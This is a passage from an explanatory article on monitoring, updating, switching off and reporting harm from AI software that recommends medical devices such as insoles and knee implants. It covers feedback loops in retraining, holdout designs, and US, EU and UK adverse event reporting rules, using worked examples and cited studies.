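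The clinics could run both pooled and separate charts, but each additional chart would add false alarms. Ten clinics with a chart for each of 15 insole components would have 150 charts. If each chart gave a false alarm about every six years, someone would have to investigate about two a month. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit the proportion of false alarms when many monitors run at once. They also recommend deciding beforehand how large a decline would matter clinically, which avoids investigating real but trivial changes.

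Hospitals can share monitoring results while protecting privacy. The system that Luis and colleagues tested analyses images inside each hospital and shares only summaries. Their study also shows that monitoring can fail for mundane reasons. The system kept raw data for 30 days, and the team tried to extract one trust's data after that, so they could not analyse that trust's images or the software's findings on them. A device clinic with the same setting would delete its records before its first refits.

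### When the records start to agree with the software

Once clinicians can see the recommendations, their agreement is no longer independent evidence of the software's performance. If a clinician's own choice matches the software's 70% of the time, and the clinician adopts the software's choice in half of the remaining cases, agreement will rise to 85% with no improvement in the software.

Agreement with the software can also rise over time. Luis and colleagues had four readers at each trust accept or reject the software's findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, agreement stayed at about 72%. At the other, where the readers were trainees doing the work alongside their clinical duties, it rose from about 70% to 82%, according to their statistical model. The study had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show whether these trainees had learned to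 trust a good tool or had stopped checking it.

Retraining on such records can make the software's mistakes permanent. Suppose 100 patients a year need a forefoot dome, and all of them got one before the clinic had software. The software recommends the dome to 60 of the 100, and clinicians notice half of the 40 omissions. Each year, the developer retrains the model on the latest prescriptions, and each version identifies 60% of the patients who have a dome in those records.

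| Year | Software recommends a dome | Patients who get one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | – | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 48 | 74 |
| 3 | 44 | 72 |

The number levels off at about 71. If clinicians trusted the software more and noticed only a fifth of its omissions, the number would fall to about 38. Every version would have a sensitivity of 60% in internal validation, so the accuracy tests would not reveal a problem. Patients who missed out on a dome would be counted as never having needed one.

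Simulations with real hospital data have produced a similar spiral in the other direction. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated updates on intensive care records that the model had influenced, and the false positive rate kept growing with the number of updates. The paper also reports that AUROC was a misleading measure of the damage, and that updating the model bit by bit on new data was riskier than refitting it on all the data.

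Using outcomes instead of prescriptions doesn't remove the problem. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a certain kind of patient. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with a predicted chance above 10%, so these patients don't get one and more of them die. The retrained model then predicts 0%. Similarly, software that predicts little benefit from a powered brace could keep it from the patients whose results would have shown the prediction was wrong.

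The feedback loop can also make good software look bad. If a program warns that an insole will probably need refitting, and the fitter takes extra care, the refit may never happen and the warning will count as an error. This could explain some of the decline that Kopanitsa measured, since staff were acting on the scores. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, warn that ignoring clinicians' responses can cause too many false alarms, and their simulations explore how over-trusting a model can delay the discovery that it has got worse. They adapted the CUSUM to allow for treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) goes further and argues that monitoring should focus mainly on changes in treatment and patients' outcomes, not on predictive accuracy.

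### Getting independent evidence, and what it costs patients

#### Hiding the recommendation for some patients

A clinic can hide the software's recommendation from the clinician for a few randomly chosen patients. The software then has no direct influence on these patients' prescriptions, and their results show how patients fare without it.

A small clinic that holds out 5% of its 20 patients a month will take almost 32 years to collect 380 of them. Holding out 20% would still take about eight years, so this remedy suits large groups of clinics.

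Holding patients out also raises an ethical problem. If the software cuts refitting from 8% to 5%, every 100 held-out patients will have three extra refits. That is defensible while nobody knows whether the software helps, but less so as evidence of benefit builds up. It is also much harder to defend for an implant than for an insole. The clinic should set a date for reviewing the arrangement, ask an ethics committee whether patients need to consent, and keep hard safety checks, such as a warning that a lens is too long for the eye, switched on for everyone.

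Balcarcel and colleagues suggest cluster-randomised trials as a larger version of this, but note that these trials can be unethical and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end. They also suggest training models to predict a patient's result under each possible treatment, which depends on the same assumptions as the weighting method for past records.

#### Recording the clinician's first choice

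Asking clinicians for their own choice before showing them the software's recommendation also helps with monitoring. This takes some appointment time, but everyone still gets the software's advice. The evidence becomes less independent over the years, though, as clinicians learn what the software tends to recommend and begin to make the same choices unprompted.

A second opinion on a random sample can show whether this is happening. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on British radiology, suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has passed as normal. For insoles, an orthotist who doesn't use the software could assess a few patients a month. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using a CUSUM to track the rate of disagreement in such audits. It discusses AI systems that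 grade other AI systems, but the method would work equally well here.

#### Collecting outcomes

After deployment, a clinic's records may agree with the software's recommendations simply because clinicians followed them. The best protection against this is to track patients' own results, such as heel pain, which don't improve just because the records agree. Collecting these results requires phone calls, questionnaires or extra visits, which are a burden for people who may find travel hard, and it means holding more personal data.

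The patients who are hardest to reach may be the ones who did badly. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have stopped wearing their insole. If half of them answer the clinic's call, compared with 90% of the others, the clinic will record an abandonment rate of 12% instead of 20%. A chart could still detect change if this bias stayed constant, but switching from phone calls to text messages might change the bias and make the insoles appear to have improved.

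### How often hospitals check

Surveys suggest that hospitals commonly check AI tools before use, but that the quality of these checks varies. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of US hospitals used such tools. University of Minnesota researchers analysed 2,425 hospitals' responses to a 2023 survey and found that 61% evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to do so, which suggests that small device clinics may be less likely to evaluate theirs.

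Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 23 of 25 health system executives (92%) surveyed in 2026 said their organisations evaluated AI from outside suppliers before using it. Some ran formal test cases with the supplier, while others relied on limited pilots. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), about the same survey, also reports significant gaps in testing environments and in how organisations measure success. The sample is small, and executives may view the testing more favourably than the staff who do it.

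Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. A hospital may therefore have to design its own monitoring.

These surveys cover hospitals and health systems, so they don't show how often orthotic and prosthetic clinics check their software. Many of those clinics have no one whose job would include this. For them, a realistic minimum is a weekly count of recommendations and missing inputs, a monthly chart of refits, and a supplier who pools results across clinics.

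### Updating the software

An alarm should prompt a search for the cause, and many causes don't require a new model. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option only after that investigation. When the Mayo Clinic introduced new scanners, the team first stopped sending the algorithm images it could not handle. The algorithm had often run for over an hour on those images before failing, longer than a specialist took to outline the arteries by hand. The team then developed a new model for the new scanners.

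For a device recommender, the response might depend on the cause like this:

| What the clinic finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new instrument reads differently | Correct the readings, or recheck the model with the new instrument |
| A product has gone or arrived | Update the catalogue and check the recommendations that change |
| An insurer has changed its rules | Keep the clinical recommendation and show the coverage separately |
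| Probabilities are too high or too low | Recalibrate, and check the result on later patients |
| The model ranks patients worse than before | Retrain it, and validate it as a new model |
| Cause unknown and patients at risk | Suspend the software |

Each release needs a named approver and a way to go back to the previous release. If a recommended device fails, the version number in the override log can show which release recommended it. *From model failure to system harm*, a September 2026 article on healthcare AI safety, reports that records of software updates are not fully linked to records of problems after release.

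Frequent updates also make problems harder to detect. If a supplier updates its software every six months, a clinic with 20 patients a month sees only 120 patients per version. That is less than a third of the number it needs to detect a rise in refitting from 5% to 8%, so a clinic of this size could not tell on its own whether an update had caused such a rise. The supplier would have to compare versions across all its clinics.

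An update to regulated software may need a new review. In the US, a manufacturer can agree on a predetermined change control plan with the FDA. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will test them. Changes that stay within the plan don't need a new application. For an insole recommender, the plan might allow recalibration and new catalogue items but exclude new inputs, such as photographs.

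*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an update should pass independent revalidation and a check against the agreed plan before release, and that monitoring results alone do not authorise a change. It also notes that no drift threshold suits every product, so the people involved have to set their own before deployment. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* illustrates the sequence with an imagined sepsis model. Staff notice fewer alerts, and monitoring shows worse calibration in some patient groups. The hospital confirms the problem by reviewing recent cases, and the developer recalibrates the model under the agreed plan. If that fails, the hospital suspends the model or returns to the earlier version.

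Software that falls outside the legal definition of a device has no plan agreed with a regulator. A clinic could ask for similar terms in its contract: notice of each update, the test results, and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

### Switching the software off

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends defining both warning and stop thresholds. For a CUSUM chart of refits, a clinic might investigate at 2.5 and suspend the software at 3.9. If the software recommends a support for the wrong foot, or a lens outside the range the eye can hold, the clinic should switch it off the same day without waiting for the chart, because a single such case shows that something is broken. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* also recommends a review whenever a known failure returns or serious harm is reported.

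Switching off a tool can also cause harm. The same article recommends verifying the fallback before disabling a tool that acts as a safeguard. A surgeon who stops using lens software can return to the manufacturer's calculator, provided someone has kept it up to date. Stocking software is harder to switch off, because a hospital that had cut its order from 17 hip cups per operation to about five, as Oettl and colleagues proposed, would first have to get the other 12 or so for each operation.

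The clinic can sometimes withdraw one component, or stop using the system for one group of patients or one type of scan, as the Mayo Clinic did, instead of switching off everything, as long as the screen shows clinicians what is missing.

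## Reporting harm

Refit charts and override logs stay inside the clinic, so someone has to file an adverse event report with a regulator or manufacturer to warn anyone else. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the US reporting system developed around physical products such as stents and hip implants. Harm from a device recommender does not fit easily into that system.

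### One oversized knee implant

In February 2025, a 67-year-old woman has a knee replaced at a US hospital. The planning software predicts implant sizes from age, sex, height and weight, but a clerk has entered her height as 168 cm instead of 158 cm. The software ranks size 5 first for the thigh bone and size 4 second. The surgeon tries a size 5, thinks it slightly wide but acceptable, and implants it. It overhangs the bone by 4 mm.

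The patient is the first to notice a problem, because her knee hurts. Many replaced knees hurt for months, so the surgeon advises her to wait. After a year she goes to another hospital, where a second surgeon sees the overhang on an X-ray and, on 14 September 2026, replaces the part with a size 4.

The implant comes under suspicion because the second hospital now has it. Under the US rules, a serious injury includes one that needs intervention to prevent permanent impairment, so an injury that needs a revision operation will usually qualify. FindLaw's *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me* gives the hospital 10 work days, until 28 September, to report to the implant's manufacturer. The hospital would need to report to the FDA as well only if the patient had died. If it didn't know who made the implant, it would report to the FDA instead of the manufacturer.

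The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days, until 28 October, to report to the FDA. It must also investigate the cause, according to *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation. It measures the returned part and finds that it is a correctly made size 5.

Blaming the surgeon who chose the implant doesn't remove the need for a report, because the rules list user error as a possible factor, along with malfunction, design and labelling. The public record therefore contains an injury, the implant's brand name and a remark that the surgeon picked the wrong size.

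The software's role in harming a patient can go unreported even if nobody conceals it. The operation note records the size implanted but not the sizes the software displayed. If the surgeon accepted the top recommendation, the override log has no entry. A second hospital that later treats the patient has never seen the plan, and its reporting duty covers only what it already knows or can learn through reasonable internal follow-up.

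The report has no obvious place for the software either. The fields in eCFR's *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit* cover the implant's brand, model, lot number and unique device identifier (the code on its label), and the dates when surgeons implanted and removed it. The closest field is "concomitant medical products", and a nurse filling in the form is unlikely to think a sizing program belongs there.

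The implant's manufacturer could still find out that software was involved. The rules treat anything it can learn by contacting the hospital as information it reasonably knows, so a thorough investigator might ask the first surgeon how they chose the size. Whether the report mentions the software depends on that conversation.

### If the software is a medical device

If the software had instead read a CT scan, it would be a device under US law, and its maker would have the same reporting duties as the implant's maker. But the software maker's 30 days to report would start only when it learned of the event, and in this case nobody has told it.

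| Sizing software | Who has to report the revision | What the FDA would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a CT scan, sold by the implant's manufacturer | That company | The implant, and the software if the company connects the two |
| Reads a CT scan, sold by another company | The implant's manufacturer, and the software's maker if it finds out | The implant |
| Uses typed-in height and weight, outside the legal definition of a device | The implant's manufacturer | The implant |

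The first row is the most favourable case because one company both receives the complaint and holds the planning files. Even then, its complaints department and software team would have to share information.

### Deadlines in December 2026

The US deadlines in this table come from the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, and the EU deadlines come from a trade guide, MedDeviceGuide's *Adverse-Event Reporting Compared*.

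| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if the public needs urgent protection |
| US hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| US hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Manufacturer selling in the EU | Serious incident | National authority | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity |
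| Manufacturer selling in Great Britain | Serious incident | MHRA | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maker of a high-risk AI system in the EU | Serious incident under the AI Act | National authority | Generally 15 days, but not yet in force for medical AI |

In the EU and Great Britain, the two-day limit applies to serious threats to public health, and the ten-day limit applies to deaths and unexpected serious declines in health. The British limits come from post-market surveillance regulations that took effect in June 2025.

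The US hospital rules also cover surgical centres, nursing homes and outpatient treatment facilities, but not physicians' offices. A podiatrist who prescribes insoles from a private office therefore has no duty to report. Most harm from insoles, such as rubbing, would fall below the threshold of serious injury anyway, though a foot ulcer leading to amputation would meet it.

US hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. If a surgeon notices before the operation that the software has printed the plan for the wrong knee, the hospital can choose whether to tell the FDA. Regulators therefore hear least about the errors that clinicians catch, which they could learn from without anyone being hurt.

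The AI Act's rule on reporting serious incidents, Article 73, applies to high-risk systems. It has no practical effect on device recommenders yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices to August 2028. Even then it may add little, because for AI that is also a medical device, the Act limits this duty to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights and leaves injuries to the device rules. A pattern of recommending badly fitting implants to women might have to be reported under Article 73, but a single oversized knee implant would not.

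The legal gap is smaller in Europe than in the US because software that recommends a treatment for a particular patient is generally a medical device in Europe. Even in Great Britain, where makers can often put such software in the lowest risk class without an outside assessment, they still have to report serious incidents. The knee case would still go unreported in Europe, but the reason would be that nobody tells the software's maker about the revision.

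### Harm recorded under another company's product

The FDA excludes software that meets all four criteria from the definition of a device, so its developer has no duty to report injuries as a device manufacturer. If the software contributes to an injury, any report of it will probably appear under the product the software recommended.

This makes a software fault hard to spot even when every hospital and implant maker follows the rules. Suppose an update makes a sizing program recommend implants that are too large for short patients, causing 30 extra revisions a year. The hospitals that use it buy knee implants from five manufacturers, so each manufacturer receives about six extra reports, which are hard to notice among its usual revision reports. If a badly made implant had caused the revisions, all 30 reports would have gone to one company. If the hospitals all bought from a single manufacturer,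 it would receive all 30 reports, and its implant would seem to be at fault even though it was sound.

Two other kinds of software fall partly into this gap. The first combines regulated and unregulated functions, a combination the FDA recognises. If one program measured bone on a CT scan and separately ranked implants by the patient's activity level, the maker's duty to report harm could depend on which function had gone wrong, and that might not be clear without an investigation. The second recommends the only clinically appropriate product. The FDA is lenient towards this kind, so in practice a maker that didn't report harm would probably face no consequences.

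The health secretary can bring excluded software back under regulation. The best evidence for doing so would be a series of injury reports that name the software, but no one is required to file such reports.

### What the FDA's database shows about AI devices

Adverse event reports on US devices have gone into a public database called MAUDE. In March 2026, the FDA announced AEMS, a new system that was due to replace MAUDE that May. The published research on AI devices uses MAUDE.

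Babic and colleagues matched 823 FDA-cleared, AI-enabled devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions and 9% injuries. Two reports were filed as deaths, but the details suggested that neither death was related to the device. Another report recorded an injury after heart software missed a problem, and the maker traced the error to a human analyst.

Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. The article's statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports conflicts with its own breakdown, in which the four most-reported product types make up only 82%. Seven reports come under OLO, the FDA's code for instruments that guide orthopaedic surgery, which is the closest category to knee planning. That is too few to reveal anything about sizing errors.

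All 943 reports also omit where the event happened, and about a third omit the date. The article gives 73% as the share that don't state whether the reporter was a health professional, but the counts printed beside that figure come to 65%. The same information is missing from 43% of reports on medical devices generally.

An analysis cited in *From model failure to system harm* covers 266 reports on machine learning devices from 2015 to 2021, of which 16% described actual harm. Most of the 266 concerned one model of mammography machine, often with mechanical faults such as a scanner arm that moved by itself. Errors by an algorithm were involved in 25. Manufacturers filed 241 reports, hospitals and similar facilities 11, and volunteers 14.

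The most relevant finding for device recommenders is that patients came to harm more often in reports that attributed the problem to the user (10 of 18, or 56%) than in reports that attributed it to the device (13%). The real gap is probably smaller, because people seldom report a user's mistake that hurt nobody. The knee case would be among the reports attributed to the user, if anyone linked it to the software at all. The closest real examples are two computer-guided spine operations in which surgeons placed screws in the wrong position. One report cited possible user error, and the other stated that the system was working within its specifications.

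Finding such reports in several countries is harder still. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, from February 2026, describes having to adapt the search to each regulator's database and screen the results by hand, because the standard names for medical devices have no codes for AI. The EU's central database for incident reports was not yet in use.

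### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than a report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, counting each recall once for every device it covered. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 of the recalls.

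Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. Recalls were still concentrated in the first year after the researchers allowed for how new most AI devices are, since a device cleared last year can't yet have had a late recall. They estimated that 3.4% of devices were recalled within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year total came in the first year. A hospital buying newly cleared software should therefore expect to watch it most closely at the start.

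Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar but less certain link. Of 903 devices, 43 had been recalled, including 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other features, devices missing this information had 1.39 times the risk of recall (interval 0.84 to 3.52), and devices with reported usage problems had 3.33 times the risk (interval 0.97 to 10.71). Both intervals include 1, the value for no difference. The researchers counted a link as evidence of higher risk if its probability was at least 80%, a fairly lenient standard.

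Ren and colleagues also found recalls for 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but for only 2.1% of standalone software. Most device recommenders are standalone software. Such software may be safer because it has no motors or needles, but its recall rate would also be low if the harm it causes were usually recorded under another product. Makers can also fix software with an update that they don't label a recall, and Lee and colleagues' count leaves out those updates.

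### Reports from operating theatres

The best-known injuries linked to AI-assisted surgery involve a navigation system, not a device recommender. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a Reuters investigation, examines the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years the system was on the market before its seller, Acclarent, announced the addition of machine learning in 2021. The agency has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

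According to those reports, at least ten patients were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says in court filings that it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection with the system or its AI. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

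The number of reports rose from about three a year to about 25, but this doesn't show that the AI made the system more dangerous. More hospitals may have used it, publicity about the strokes may have prompted more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event. Integra's reply is also limited, because if the reports can't show that the AI caused the injuries, they can't rule it out either.

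Reuters also describes at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic replied that it had reviewed all 16, that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, and that no patient was harmed. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, software for prenatal ultrasound, mislabelled fetal body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate any safety issue.

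Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern faults such as a loose cable or a broken sensor, so the total is weak evidence about AI.

The FDA may also have fewer people able to interpret such reports. About 15 of the 40 scientists in the unit that tested medical AI were laid off or left in early 2025, according to current and former staff. The health department's spokesperson told Reuters that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and is still recruiting specialists.

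### Why report counts can't give rates

The number of reports about a product depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = N \times h \times q$$

Here *N* is the number of patients who used the product, *h* is the share of them it harmed, and *q* is the share of harmed patients whose cases someone reported. Only the number of reports is public. The following invented example gives the true figures for two sizing programs.

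| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (*N*) | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients harmed | 200 | 40 |
| Share of harm reported (*q*) | 20% | 10% |
| Reports | 40 | 4 |
| True rate of harm (*h*) | 0.2% | 4% |

Program A has ten times as many reports, but Program B is 20 times as likely to harm a patient. With real products, people outside the company often don't even know the number of patients.

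Babic and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. A blood glucose meter had 275 reports, many of them about users' mistakes, such as a customer using expired test strips. A hospital monitoring platform had two, both about emergency alerts that failed to reach the staff who needed them. The failed alerts sound more dangerous. The researchers also point out that a company may have many reports because it is conscientious about filing them.

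Companies can also file too few reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research which found that the FDA had accepted incomplete, inaccurate and late information from some manufacturers. The researchers estimated that, as a result, at least 12,000 adverse events across all types of medical devices were not counted.

Malfunctions are also hard to identify in software that gives probabilities. Babic and colleagues ask whether a device has malfunctioned if it gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease that the patient turns out not to have. One patient's result cannot settle this, because even if the device is accurate, one in five patients given an 80% chance should not have the disease. If the device gave 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, it would clearly be faulty, but no single patient's report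 would show it.

The same is true of knee sizing. A surgeon who sees one implant that is a size too large can regard it as an ordinary near miss. The pattern appears only when someone monitors many patients and compares recommendations with results. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to the training data and to the settings where clinicians use the product.

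### What a useful report would contain

The table fills in the details that would have solved the knee case. The example is invented, including the version number, probabilities and patient count.

| Detail | In the knee case | Field on the US hospital form |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended device | Size 5 thigh-bone part, with lot number and unique device identifier | Yes |
| Software and version | Version 3.2 | No, except perhaps as a "concomitant" product |
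| Inputs | Woman, 67, 168 cm, 74 kg | Age, gender and weight, but not height |
| What the screen showed | Size 5 at 58%, size 4 at 37% | No |
| Clinician's decision | Accepted size 5 | No |
| Harm | Overhang, pain, revision on 14 September 2026 | Yes |
| Patients planned with this version | 640 | No |

A hospital could put the missing details in the free-text description of the event, but few would think to do so. Anyone who listed the model's inputs in the report would probably notice that the patient isn't 168 cm tall. The fault would then lie with the height entry, because the model handled the height it received correctly and the implant was sound. A warning when a typed height differs from the patient's earlier records would prevent the next case.

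The version number matters because software changes after it goes on sale. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had undergone version updates. Without the version number, an investigator might test the current release, find nothing wrong, and close the case even though the previous release was faulty. The count of patients gives a hospital a denominator, so it can at least compare rates of reported harm between two versions of the same program.

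Sharing the inputs puts privacy at risk, because a patient's age, weight and rare deformity may identify them. The full record could go to the manufacturer and regulator, and a shorter version could be made public.

Clinicians and patients can already report harm voluntarily, through the FDA's MedWatch programme in the US or the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme in the UK. US hospitals can also share incidents confidentially with patient safety organisations, which a 2005 law created so that staff could examine mistakes without producing evidence for a lawsuit. Confidentiality probably makes people more candid, but it also stops outside researchers and patients at other hospitals from benefiting from the lessons.

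Joint replacement registries may be more useful than any of these for implant sizing because they record operations that went well along with those that needed revision, which provides the denominator for calculating revision rates. If a registry also recorded the planning program and its version, it could be used to compare revision rates between programs across all implant brands. The 30 extra revisions in the earlier example would then be counted together instead of in five separate groups.

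### Should makers of unregulated software have to report?

Supporters of a duty to report can point out that the current rules on who must report harm have little to do with danger. A program that chooses a knee implant size from a typed-in height can lead to the same revision surgery as one that reads a CT scan, and it is less accurate. Voluntary reporting is also a poor substitute, judging by the fact that only 14 of the 266 reports on machine learning devices were voluntary. And a maker that never has to record complaints can truthfully tell buyers that it knows of no injuries.

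The first argument against a reporting duty is that Congress took this software out of device law partly because a clinician can check the basis of its advice, and the duty would bring back some of the burden. It would also be hard to decide who is covered, since the same legal category could include a hospital's own reminder system, a guideline turned into a web form, and the drug alerts that clinicians override in large numbers. If every bad outcome after an ignored alert had to be reported, regulators would receive many reports about events unrelated to the software. A small developer might withdraw a useful free tool to avoid the duty.

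The poor quality of existing reports supports the opponents' case. If manufacturers with a legal duty to report and a compliance department leave the event date out of a third of their reports, a two-person software company is unlikely to do better.

RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a compromise proposed by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner. He wants Congress to write specific rules for AI models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, so that they are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. A duty to report serious harm, without a review before sale, would be a similar compromise for commercial recommenders.

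A smaller, less burdensome change would catch much of the harm. Hospitals and implant manufacturers already have to report a revision like the one in the knee case, so the FDA could add a question to their forms asking whether software recommended the device or its size and, if so, which program and version. The software's maker would have no new duty, and nobody would have to prove that the software was at fault. Over a few years, the answers would show whether one program was repeatedly named in reports of oversized implants from different companies.

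That question would work only if hospitals kept the plan with the implant record, so that a second hospital could ask for it years later. It would not help with insoles and braces, which seldom cause harm serious enough to require a report. For those devices, the clinic's refit records will probably remain the only evidence of harm.
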